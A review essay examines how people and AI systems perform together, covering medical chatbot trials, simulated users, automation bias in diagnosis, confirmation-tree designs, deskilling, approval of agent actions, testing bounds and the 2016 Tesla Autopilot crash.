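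The later loss, between the conversation and the final answer, has more to do with how people judge advice. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were relevant. Of the conditions users listed in their final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so users were only slightly better than chance at picking out the relevant ones.

None of the three chatbot groups did significantly better or worse than the control group at choosing a course of action. Across all four groups, 43.0% of answers were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and people tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. The control group did better at naming a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13).

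### Exam questions and simulated users

Recruiting over a thousand people is slow and expensive, so developers usually test medical chatbots without them. Bean and colleagues checked whether two common substitutes would have predicted their results.

The first was a set of 236 questions, in the style of medical licensing exams, about conditions that appeared in the scenarios. The models' exam scores were higher than their users' scores for naming conditions in all 30 combinations of model and scenario, and higher than their users' scores for choosing a course of action in 26 of the 30. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. The exam scores also did little to predict which scenarios people would find hard. Some of this may be noise, since one scenario had only six matching questions and another had ten. But exam questions also skip the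 step of selecting the relevant facts, which the examiner has already done and where many conversations failed.

The second substitute was a simulated user. The researchers told GPT-4o to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and let it consult each of the three models, in 300 conversations overall. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right course of action in 57.3%. They did much better than real people but worse at naming conditions than GPT-4o did when asked directly, so the simulation reproduced only part of the drop in performance seen with real people.

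The simulated users also struggled with different scenarios from the ones people found hard. When simulated users scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, people scored only two to three points higher for the course of action and no higher for naming conditions. If the simulated users were a good substitute, people would also have scored about ten points higher. People given the same scenario reached different answers, but in 26 of the 30 combinations the simulated users' choices of action were either all right or all wrong.

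*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why AI agents can do better with simulated users than with people. It examines a customer-service test in which an agent handles airline and retail requests and a language model normally plays the customer. For the study, 451 people and 31 simulators played the customer in the same 165 tasks. A person might ask for help with a return and give a first name, while a simulator often supplies the full name, email address and order number at once. Short messages made up 29% of people's turns but 1% of GPT-4o's when it played the customer. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

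More capable models were not reliably more realistic simulators. In a small trial, Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings about how people behave. It made some features more lifelike but lowered the overall match with people from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The agent did worse with four models specially trained to imitate people than with real customers, probably because those models followed the task instructions poorly.

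A simulator can also be less accurate for some groups of people than for others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of the retail tasks with people in four countries. Among US participants, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated results were off by an average of 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A company that tested only with the simulator would not discover that its agent served one group worse.

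Seshadri and colleagues also report that simulation underestimates success on the hardest tasks, but this may be partly a statistical artefact. They defined the hardest tasks as those that failed in all five simulated runs. Some of these failures will have been bad luck, so the success rate on these tasks would probably be higher in any new run, with or without people.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then checking the conclusions with people on a smaller set of tasks, which is a reasonable way to save money. They caution that their results may not apply to medical conversations, but the simulated patients in Bean and colleagues' study did not match real people either.

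### How far the Oxford result carries

Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 to play a patient described in a written scenario. A real patient in pain has more reason to persist and can answer questions that a scenario does not cover. But she also has to notice her symptoms and put them into words, whereas the participants could read theirs off the page. So it is unclear whether real patients would do better or worse.

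Low pay may have made some participants careless, which would widen the gap between how the models performed alone and how they performed with users. Low pay does not explain why chatbot users named fewer relevant conditions than the control group, who received the same pay.

The scoring may also exaggerate the gap. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so longer lists had a better chance. People listed 1.33 conditions on average, and a model asked for all relevant conditions may well list more. Choosing a course of action avoids this problem because everyone gives exactly one answer. GPT-4o's users did at least 20 points worse than the model alone on that choice, and at least 60 points worse on naming conditions. The 20-point gap is the safer estimate of how much worse the results are when the scenario reaches the model through a person.

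The control group could search the web, as most people in the UK can, which makes the comparison realistic. But because the study compared chatbots with the web, a chatbot might still help someone who has no source as good as the NHS website. AI-written summaries were still uncommon in search results when the study took place, so it would be harder today to keep a control group from using AI.

The age of the models is a more serious limitation. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now far behind the best available. A newer model might ask better questions or recognise a condition from fewer clues. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with members of the public and 2026 models yet.

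The available tests of newer systems use written cases without human users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026 on 60 cases, each in 16 versions. The tool recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but in 52% of all emergencies it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. When the text included friends or relatives playing down the symptoms, its recommendations in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care (odds ratio 11.7, 95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6).

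In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 gave the best answers of three models to patients' questions about breathing problems, but all three underestimated the urgency of some cases. Newer models therefore still make mistakes that matter, even with a full written case, and at least one product is sensitive to how people describe their symptoms. Neither test measured how much of the 2024 gap between models and their users remains.

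### Testing before the question has formed

Even a test with real people can start too late. Bean and colleagues gave participants an organised description of their symptoms and two clear questions to answer, whereas a real patient may start with a vague worry and a wrong guess about its cause. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) calls the distance between such a worry and a problem a clinician can act on the "preformulation gap".

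Doctors close this gap by taking a history, which means asking about the symptoms, when they began, other illnesses and medicines. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and history alone matched the final diagnosis for 66 patients. In most medical benchmarks, someone has already taken the history and written it up, so a high score can't show that a chatbot would have obtained the same facts from a patient. That doesn't show that chatbots are bad at obtaining them, though.

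Hua and colleagues ran a small test in July 2026. They wrote four scripts in which a patient opens with a brief, misspelled message and reveals signs of danger later, and tried them on three models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 9 of the 12 first replies, the model gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. One patient mentioned a sore leg and a possible pulled muscle, and all three models offered treatment for a strain. The patient later mentioned a swollen calf after a long journey and the use of birth control, which together suggest a blood clot. The models were more careful with a patient who opened with chest pain, so the problem was greatest when the first message sounded harmless.

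A short instruction to ask questions before giving advice reduced the 9 to zero. But it did not solve the problem in a second version of the test, in which a simulated patient revealed medical facts only when the model asked for them. One patient, who was vomiting, had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, a combination that can be life-threatening. Before the script disclosed the missed injection, the diabetes came up in one of three runs without the instruction and in none of three with it. Every model identified the danger after the disclosure, which shows that they had the necessary medical knowledge but had failed to ask the question that would have made it useful.

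This evidence is thin because the researchers ran each script once per model and condition, scored the results themselves and did not give the same task to doctors. The simulated patient was a language model, although a limit on reply length kept it from revealing too much. The models' final advice was usually cautious, so the test does not show that chatbots often miss emergencies.

It does show that testers can measure history-taking separately from diagnosis. Hua and colleagues recommend using both fixed scripts, which give every model the same facts, and adaptive scripts, which show whether the model asks for them. The share of complete inputs, *c*, then depends on the system as well as its users. A chatbot can raise *c* by asking about diabetes, and an ultrasound program could raise it by rejecting a poor image and requesting another. A test set that contains only complete inputs doesn't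 measure either behavior.

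## How people judge what the system tells them

Even when a model has all the facts and gives the right answer, the user still has to decide whether to believe it. The chatbot users in the Oxford experiment did this only slightly better than chance.

### The accuracy of person and system together

Researchers speak of a human-AI team when they treat the person and the system as one unit and measure the joint result. Take a task with two possible answers, such as "normal" and "abnormal". Let *a* now stand for the system's accuracy, *c* for the share of its right advice that the person accepts, and *o* for the share of its wrong advice that she rejects. The team is right if the system is right and she accepts its advice, or if the system is wrong and she rejects it, since only the right answer is then left. So

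$$\text{team accuracy}=a\,c+(1-a)\,o.$$

Suppose a doctor accepts 95% of right advice and rejects 30% of wrong advice. The team scores 88.5% (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30) with a system that is 90% accurate, and 69% with one that is 60% accurate.

Whether 88.5% is a good result depends on the comparison. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, propose two standards of success. The team can beat the system alone, or it can at least not fall below the person alone. If the doctor is right 80% of the time without help, her results look like this:

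| System alone | Doctor alone | Team | Beats the system? | At least as good as the doctor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 88.5% | No | Yes |
| 80% | 80% | 82% | Yes | Yes |
| 60% | 80% | 69% | Yes | No |

The doctor behaves the same way in all three rows. With these habits, the team meets both standards only if the system's accuracy is between about 77% and 86%. A study that makes only one of the two comparisons can therefore report success or failure for the same behaviour.

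Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so that *c* and *o* are both high. This requires a doctor to tell right advice from wrong, because trusting the system more raises *c* but lowers *o*, and trusting it less does the reverse. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice in place of one's own checking, shows up as a low *o*. When the program is wrong, the doctor gets 30% of cases right with its advice. She would get 80% of them right without it if its mistakes were unrelated to hers.

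### A heart-sound program that gets steadily worse

Schlicker and colleagues tested what happens to a team when the system fails. They recruited 48 German-speaking participants and describe them as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice they believed came from an AI system with 96% accuracy. The researchers had set the advice by hand. It was right for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

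Half of the participants saw the advice before they heard the recording. The others had to give their own answer first and could revise it after seeing the advice. This technique, called cognitive forcing, is meant to keep people thinking for themselves.

Team accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The teams did worse than the system in the first block, but in the other three they did better than the system and worse than people working unaided. The unaided comparison comes from the group that answered first, which had recorded its judgements without help. The accuracy of those judgements did not decline significantly, so the later recordings were probably no harder than the earlier ones.

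In the last block *a* is zero, so the team's accuracy equals *o*, which means participants rejected 58% of the wrong advice. In the first block, the formula gives a score of 81% only if participants accepted between 79% and 91% of the right advice, so they rejected at least 9% of it even while the system worked well.

Answering first did not help. In the last block, the group that answered first scored 52% and the other group 65%, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. With 24 people in each group, this is weak evidence that the technique does harm, but the result does not support using it as a safeguard.

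Few participants realised that the system had become less reliable. Afterwards, 6 of the 48 mentioned it, and 18 reported it when asked directly about changes. Average trust in the system fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Participants' confidence in their own answers also fell, although their unaided answers were as good as before.

Part of the explanation may be that a moderate decline is hard for users to notice. A person who is right 80% of the time will disagree with a 90% accurate system in about 26% of cases, if their mistakes are unrelated, and with a 60% accurate system in about 44%. Over ten recordings, that is roughly three disagreements versus four. A disagreement also doesn't show who is wrong, and someone who believes the system is 96% accurate has good reason to doubt their own answer. This doesn't explain the last block, where a person who is right 80% of the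 time would disagree with the system eight times out of ten.

The experiment has limits. Participants heard recordings in a quiet room, with no patient to examine and no other clinical information. Real doctors are often tired and short of time. Everyone went through the four blocks in the same order, which may have affected the results. The last block combined useless advice with mismatched pictures, so the researchers can't separate the two effects. Real faults are also likely to be subtler than a collapse to zero within 40 cases, which could make them harder to notice.

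### Wrong advice from scanners and chatbots

In the best-known earlier experiment, people were even less able to resist wrong advice. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026) reports the results in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning.

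| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Sánchez points out that a system in clinical use would make far fewer errors than 12 in 40. If the suggestions were right 95% of the time and the radiologists behaved as they did here, the inexperienced group would score 77% overall and the very experienced group 80%. The gap between the groups, which was 26 points on wrong suggestions, would be about 4 points overall. This would not help the patients with wrong suggestions, and radiologists who rarely met a mistake might reject even fewer wrong suggestions.

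According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers also acknowledged that they did not compare these results with reading without AI. In a smaller study that Sánchez describes, ten NHS breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The readers seem to have taken the absence of a prompt on these cancers as reassurance.

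Evidence on whether experience protects people is mixed. It helped in the mammogram experiment, but Schlicker and colleagues found no effect. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, in which those with more training were much less susceptible (odds ratio 0.09). That result needs repeating because the sample was so small.

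When a chatbot gives wrong advice, it still writes fluently and gives reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician.

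Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with altered advice scored 73.3%, according to reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the cases contained errors, so the drop in score on those cases was probably about twice as large.

This loss may just be the ordinary effect of bad information, whatever its source. The trial can't rule that out, because it compared only good and bad advice from a chatbot, with no group that got bad advice from a colleague or no advice at all. Sánchez cites an experiment that supports this explanation. Researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and it harmed their diagnoses to a similar extent.

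The choice of remedy depends on the cause, though the cause makes no difference to the patient. If physicians defer too much to machines, warnings about machines should help. If they can't tell right advice from wrong regardless of its source, they need a quicker way to check it. The trial doesn't show whether the AI course helped, because every participant had taken it.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained planted errors in three cases. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, beside each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. The second group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval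 1.4 to 13.9).

The researchers call this a nudge, but the traffic light also gave physicians new information. It averaged the ratings of three language models from different families, so a red light was in effect a second opinion. Those models may also detect an error planted in otherwise sound advice more easily than a mistake they would have made themselves, so the benefit could be smaller in practice.

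All of these experiments used invented cases or test sets. There is less evidence from live clinics, although a trial in Kenya recorded how clinicians responded to alerts. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, another live trial, looked for signs that physicians had adopted a chatbot's assessments wholesale. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of assisted physicians from those of unassisted ones, and the two groups' diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is evidence against widespread copying, but the results could look the same if physicians had ignored the chatbot, so they don't show that physicians could tell good advice from bad.

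### Why some teams do better than others

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured the person alone, the system alone and the two together. On average, the two together did 0.64 standard deviations better than the person alone (measured by Hedges' *g*), but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

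That second average combines opposite results. When people were better than the system, the team tended to beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the system was better, the team tended to do worse than the system alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments, in which the system was 73% accurate on both. People alone were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, and teams were 69% accurate. At identifying birds, people alone were 81% accurate and teams 90%, so the teams must have been right about at least 63% of the pictures that the system got wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the system.

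Most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn when to overrule the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers behind the pooled results. A typical participant judged 30 cases in a single session, without practice and without learning the right answers. Only ten papers included conditions in which participants did learn them. Among experiments in which the AI's advice came with an explanation, teams did better than either the person or the AI alone when participants learned the answers (*g* = 0.30), and worse than the better of the two when they did not (*g* = −0.31). The first figure is very uncertain, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48, and no experiment assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. Feedback may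 also help less in practice, because real outcomes often arrive late or not at all.

People may also benefit more from AI when they can judge their own accuracy. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) analysed 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. AI predictions raised their average accuracy only from 90.1% to 90.6%. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more, though the association was small, at about half a percentage point per standard deviation.

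### Advice that is quick to check

Reviewers working with an AI assistant did better than either the reviewers or the assistant alone in a recent study of default judgments, which courts issue against people who do not respond to a lawsuit. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County receives up to 30,000 requests for such judgments in debt cases each year, and its staff have about four minutes to check each one. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built a language-model assistant that checks a case against seven legal requirements. For each recommendation, it quotes the relevant passages and links to the page.

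The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and had each review 12 cases, with or without the assistant. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took about a quarter less time. The last column of the table, which is not from the study, shows the score a reviewer would get by approving every case unread, calculated from the number of defects that Worledge and colleagues report.

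| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Team | Approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment proven and recent enough | 78% | 87% | 88% | 84% |
| Amount of the written-off debt proven | 86% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Debtor's address proven | 85% | 89% | 92% | 91% |
| Every owner of the debt documented | 88% | 92% | 93% | 97% |
| Debtor's agreement to the debt documented | 95% | 96% | 98% | 100% |
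| Sworn declaration included | 97% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 91% |

The team did better than both the students and the assistant on six of the seven requirements, although its advantage over the assistant was not statistically significant. But accuracy is a poor measure of error detection here because most cases met most requirements. A reviewer who approved everything would have outscored the unaided students on all seven requirements and the team on at least three, as the last column shows.

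Whether the reviewer notices a defect matters more to a defendant. The assistant seems to have helped defendants most on the last requirement, where the team was less accurate than the assistant alone. Students rejected the faulty request in 17 of 18 reviews with the assistant, compared with 11 of 18 without it. For the other requirements, the number of defects caught changed by at most two. Worledge and colleagues warn that there were too few defects for firm conclusions.

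The students still accepted some wrong recommendations they would probably have got right alone, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. The design may explain why. A case file averages 55 pages, and finding a payment date in it takes much longer than confirming one that someone has already located. The students saved the most time on requirements that involved this kind of search. Sánchez offers a similar explanation for why AI has helped doctors detect growths and tumours but not reason through complex cases. A doctor can check a marked spot on an image at a glance, but checking a diagnosis takes nearly as much thought as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

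Court staff have more experience than the students but may not do as well, because the students had up to ten minutes per case and a checklist that the court does not normally use.

### Keeping the two judgments apart

A different approach avoids asking people to judge advice at all. In the "hybrid confirmation tree", a person and an AI system each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer either, decides. Suppose each person is right with probability *p*, the system with probability *a*, and their mistakes are unrelated. The result is right whenever both people would be right, and also whenever exactly one of them would be right and the system is right too:

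$$\text{accuracy of the tree}=p^2+2p(1-p)\,a.$$

When people are 80% accurate, the tree is 92.8% accurate with a 90% accurate system and 83.2% accurate with a 60% accurate one. In both cases the tree beats the person and the system, whereas the doctor who received advice failed to beat one or the other. If the system were always wrong, the tree would still be 64% accurate, while the advised doctor would be 30% accurate.

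In practice, cases that mislead the AI often mislead people too. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested the tree on ten existing datasets with over 41,000 human judgments, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake videos. In all ten, the tree did better than giving people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

People who received advice held on to their own answers too firmly. In about 21 of every 100 cases, the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong. Advised people switched to the AI's answer in 34% of these cases, while the tree's second person agreed with the AI in 71%. In another 13 of every 100, the AI was wrong and the person was right. Advised people did better in these cases, keeping their right answer 80% of the time, while the second person agreed with the first person only 47% of the time. The tree did better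 overall because the first kind of case was more common.

Radiologists in the mammogram experiment made the opposite mistake when they gave in to wrong suggestions. Both mistakes reduce accuracy, and a campaign against automation bias could make people more stubborn.

The tree also clarifies why answering first did not help in the heart-sound experiment. Participants there could abandon their independent judgment, whereas the tree keeps it. However, the tree required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. The researchers also compared two people and a system with one person and a system, and they recombined judgments that people had already made, so they have yet to show that the tree works in a busy clinic. The tree did worse than advice with explanations in some tests on fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were barely better than chance.

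### The case for removing the person

If the system does better alone than with a person, removing the person seems natural. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, those without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) derives a general rule from a mathematical model of how people combine evidence. Under this rule, an organisation should hide the AI's advice when the AI is weak, show it when the AI is of middling strength, and automate the decision once the AI is strong enough.

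The boundaries depend partly on how much the two sources of evidence overlap. If a doctor and a program both react to the same loud murmur, their agreement is one piece of evidence, but the doctor may count it as two. In the model, this double-counting can make a team less accurate when the AI improves. A little distrust of the AI can then protect the doctor. In the data Kong and colleagues analysed, however, distrust made people less accurate. The 643 participants answered multiple-choice questions, and help from a language model raised their accuracy by 21 points. But they gave its answers only about a quarter of the weight they should have, and GPT-4o alone did better than the people using it.

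The main objection to automation is that it removes protection against the system's failures. In the example at the start, removing the doctor raises accuracy from 88.5% to 90% as long as the system works. If the system's accuracy drops to 60%, removing her lowers accuracy from 69% to 60%. If all mistakes matter equally, the 1.5-point gain and the 9-point loss balance when the system is faulty a seventh of the time. If the system instead fails completely, the loss is 30 points, and the two balance when it fails about 5% of the time.

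This protection is limited because a team that scores 69% is still worse than the doctor alone at 80%, so patients are safe only if someone notices the fault and switches the system off. The heart-sound experiment suggests that doctors have difficulty noticing faults when they see one case at a time. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers may be better at noticing them because they can track results across many patients. A hospital could therefore automate some decisions and still watch for failures, but it would need people who can take over when one occurs.

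GPT-4's 92% also comes from written cases, in which someone had already taken the patient's history. Automation is easier to defend when the input is standard. Sánchez reports that in a trial of 900 people with diabetes, a system that detects eye disease from photographs had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% without a specialist checking its readings.

An organisation can also divide the task, giving the system only the parts it does better. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments, out of more than a hundred, that assigned separate parts to people and the system in advance. The average effect across those three was positive (*g* = 0.22) but far from conclusive.

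### How reliance changes with use

Most of these studies lasted one session, but *c* and *o* will change over months. A reviewer who has to check a hundred outputs to find one mistake gains little from each check, so it is reasonable for her to check less as the system's good record grows. Her *o* then falls even though the system hasn't changed, and this does no visible harm until the system starts to make more mistakes.

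An update can do harm even if it makes the system more accurate. Kong and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Bansal and colleagues for the finding that a more capable AI can hurt team performance. This can happen when people have learned where a system tends to fail and the update changes where it fails.

Suppose 20 of every 100 heart recordings are noisy. The old program is right about all 80 clear recordings and 8 of the noisy ones, so it is 88% accurate. The doctor using it has learned to accept its advice on clear recordings and to trust her own ears on noisy ones, where she is right 16 times out of 20. Together they are 96% accurate. The new program is right about 74 clear recordings and 19 noisy ones, so it is 93% accurate. If the doctor keeps her old habits, the team is right about 74 + 16 recordings, or 90%. The update would therefore look like a 5-point improvement in a test of the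 program alone, even though it lowers the team's accuracy by 6 points.

People may also lose the skill they need to disagree with the system. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), whose study Sánchez describes, looked at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

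The drop might reflect a change in patients or some other trend over those months, because the study didn't assign the AI at random. It also can't show whether the loss lasts. A prospective design suits the question better. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) uses one with endoscopists of different levels of experience.

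If skill does decline, even the confirmation tree becomes less accurate. With a 90% accurate system, its accuracy drops from 92.8% to 86.8% when people's own accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. The decline also undermines the second standard of success, because a team can become "no worse than the person alone" simply because the person has got worse. A hospital that wants to use this standard should measure its staff's accuracy before it installs the system.

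### Approving what an agent does

AI agents carry out tasks such as editing files or sending messages, and many ask a person for permission before they act. The team formula applies here too, where the right decisions are to approve safe actions and refuse harmful ones. But the experiments above dealt with diagnoses, reviews and images, so their values of *c* and *o* may not apply to permission requests. A programmer may understand a proposed change to her own code very well, but she may also face hundreds of requests a day, nearly all of them harmless. An approved deletion can also take effect before anyone checks it again.

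The share of requests that people approve is a poor measure of how carefully they read them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. A perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. A reviewer who approves every safe request and 7 of the harmful ones approves 99.7%, and someone who clicks "yes" every time approves 100%. A company would struggle to tell the three apart by these rates unless it knew which requests were harmful, for instance because it had planted some itself.

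## Uses that the tests did not anticipate

Participants in all these experiments used the system for the task the researchers set. In ordinary work, nobody makes people keep to the intended task. A clinic might buy the heart-sound program for routine appointments with older patients, and within a month a nurse might be using it on a teenager who fainted at football practice. She may get a useful answer, but the test score is not a reason to expect one.

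Use can depart from the plan in four ways, which affect different parts of the field-error formula.

| Departure | Heart-sound example | What the test result no longer covers |
|---|---|---|
| New conditions | A paramedic records in a moving ambulance | The input that reaches the program |
| New users | A worried relative records at home | The knowledge and skill of the person who decides |
| A new purpose | An insurer uses the score to set premiums | The outcome that matters and the cost of a mistake |
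| More weight on the output | A doctor cancels a planned scan because the screen does not show "refer" | How far the decision depends on the program |

New conditions are a form of distribution shift that someone has chosen. A use that departs from the developers' plans in one way also tends to depart from them in others. For example, a pharmacist who uses a program to offer heart checks in a noisy shop is a new user in new conditions. If she sends people home because the program did not flag them, she also relies on it more than its developers planned.

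People who do these things are often being sensible. A statement of intended use records what the developers tested, which may be much narrower than what works. If the next free echocardiogram is three months away, an untested reading may be the best information the nurse can get, and doctors prescribe medicines for unapproved uses on similar reasoning. Other people never read the instructions, or ignore them because nothing happens when they do. Many have tried the tool in the new setting and found that it worked, which is weaker evidence than it feels. (Some depart in the opposite direction and leave the tool switched off, a problem that trials have to allow for.)

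### What 3,000 clean tests rule out

Suppose a system fails on any given case with probability *p*, and testers run *n* independent cases without a single failure. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit on *p* at 95% confidence is the failure rate that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

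By the rule of three, testers who see no failures in 3,000 tests can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. To be equally confident that it is below one in a million, they would need three million tests without a failure. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) calls it infeasible to establish such low rates by testing, and notes that the US military relies on analysis instead when it fields systems containing explosives.

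The 0.1% applies only to cases like those in the tests. If a share *w* of field use is different, then

$$\text{overall failure rate}=(1-w)\,p_{tested}+w\,p_{untested}.$$

Suppose *w* is 5% and the system fails in a fifth of the untested cases. The overall bound is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 1.1%, which is eleven times the 0.1% from the tests. If nobody knows anything about the untested cases, the system might fail in all of them, and the bound is about 5.1%.

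| Clean tests of the anticipated use | Overall bound if the other 5% fails 20% of the time | Overall bound if nothing is known about the other 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1.10% | 5.10% |
| 30,000 | 1.01% | 5.01% |
| 300,000 | 1.00% | 5.00% |

Running a hundred times as many tests of the anticipated kind barely moves either figure. Sixty clean tests of the neglected kind would do far more. They would limit the failure rate there to 5% and the overall rate to about 0.35%. (Each of the two limits behind that sum holds with 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90%.)

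To run those sixty tests, though, testers have to know what the neglected uses are and sample them fairly. Sparrow and colleagues argue that statistical sampling will not work for autonomous systems, because nobody is likely to know the distribution of situations the systems will face, even when no enemy is trying to confuse them. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) makes the related point that developers can get data on events that have not happened yet only by simulating them.

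The rule of three also explains why personal experience can mislead. A driver whose car has handled 300 junctions without trouble can rule out a failure rate above 1% per junction. But if a truck crosses in front of the car at only one junction in 10,000, he would very likely have the same clean record even if the car could never stop for a crossing truck.

### Driver assistance outside its intended roads

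On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 mph hit the side of a truck turning across its path, killing the car's driver. He had switched on Autopilot, which steers within a lane and controls speed while the driver watches the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board's crash report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), compares Tesla's instructions with what its software allowed.

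Tesla told drivers in the owner's manual that the steering function was for highways that vehicles enter and leave only by ramps, and that they must keep their hands on the wheel. But the software let them use the function wherever it detected lane markings. Vehicles could enter both main roads on this trip without using a ramp, but the software classed the one where the crash happened as "preferred" and would have let the driver go at up to 90 mph. Ramp-only access matters because it keeps out crossing traffic, which Tesla had not designed Autopilot to detect.

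A good score in track tests could have hidden this. After the crash, the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), tested the same Tesla model and a Mercedes on a track. The Tesla's emergency braking avoided most rear-end crashes, but neither car responded effectively to a vehicle crossing its path. None of the manufacturers NHTSA asked said their emergency braking was meant to handle crossing traffic, and NHTSA found no defect in the design.

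So safety depended on the driver noticing what the car could not detect. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, but it detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds in total. The car displayed seven warnings and sounded six chimes, and he always responded before the second, louder chime. He did not brake or steer before the impact, although the NTSB concluded that he had time to prevent the crash. The sensor in the steering wheel could not detect whether he was looking at the road.

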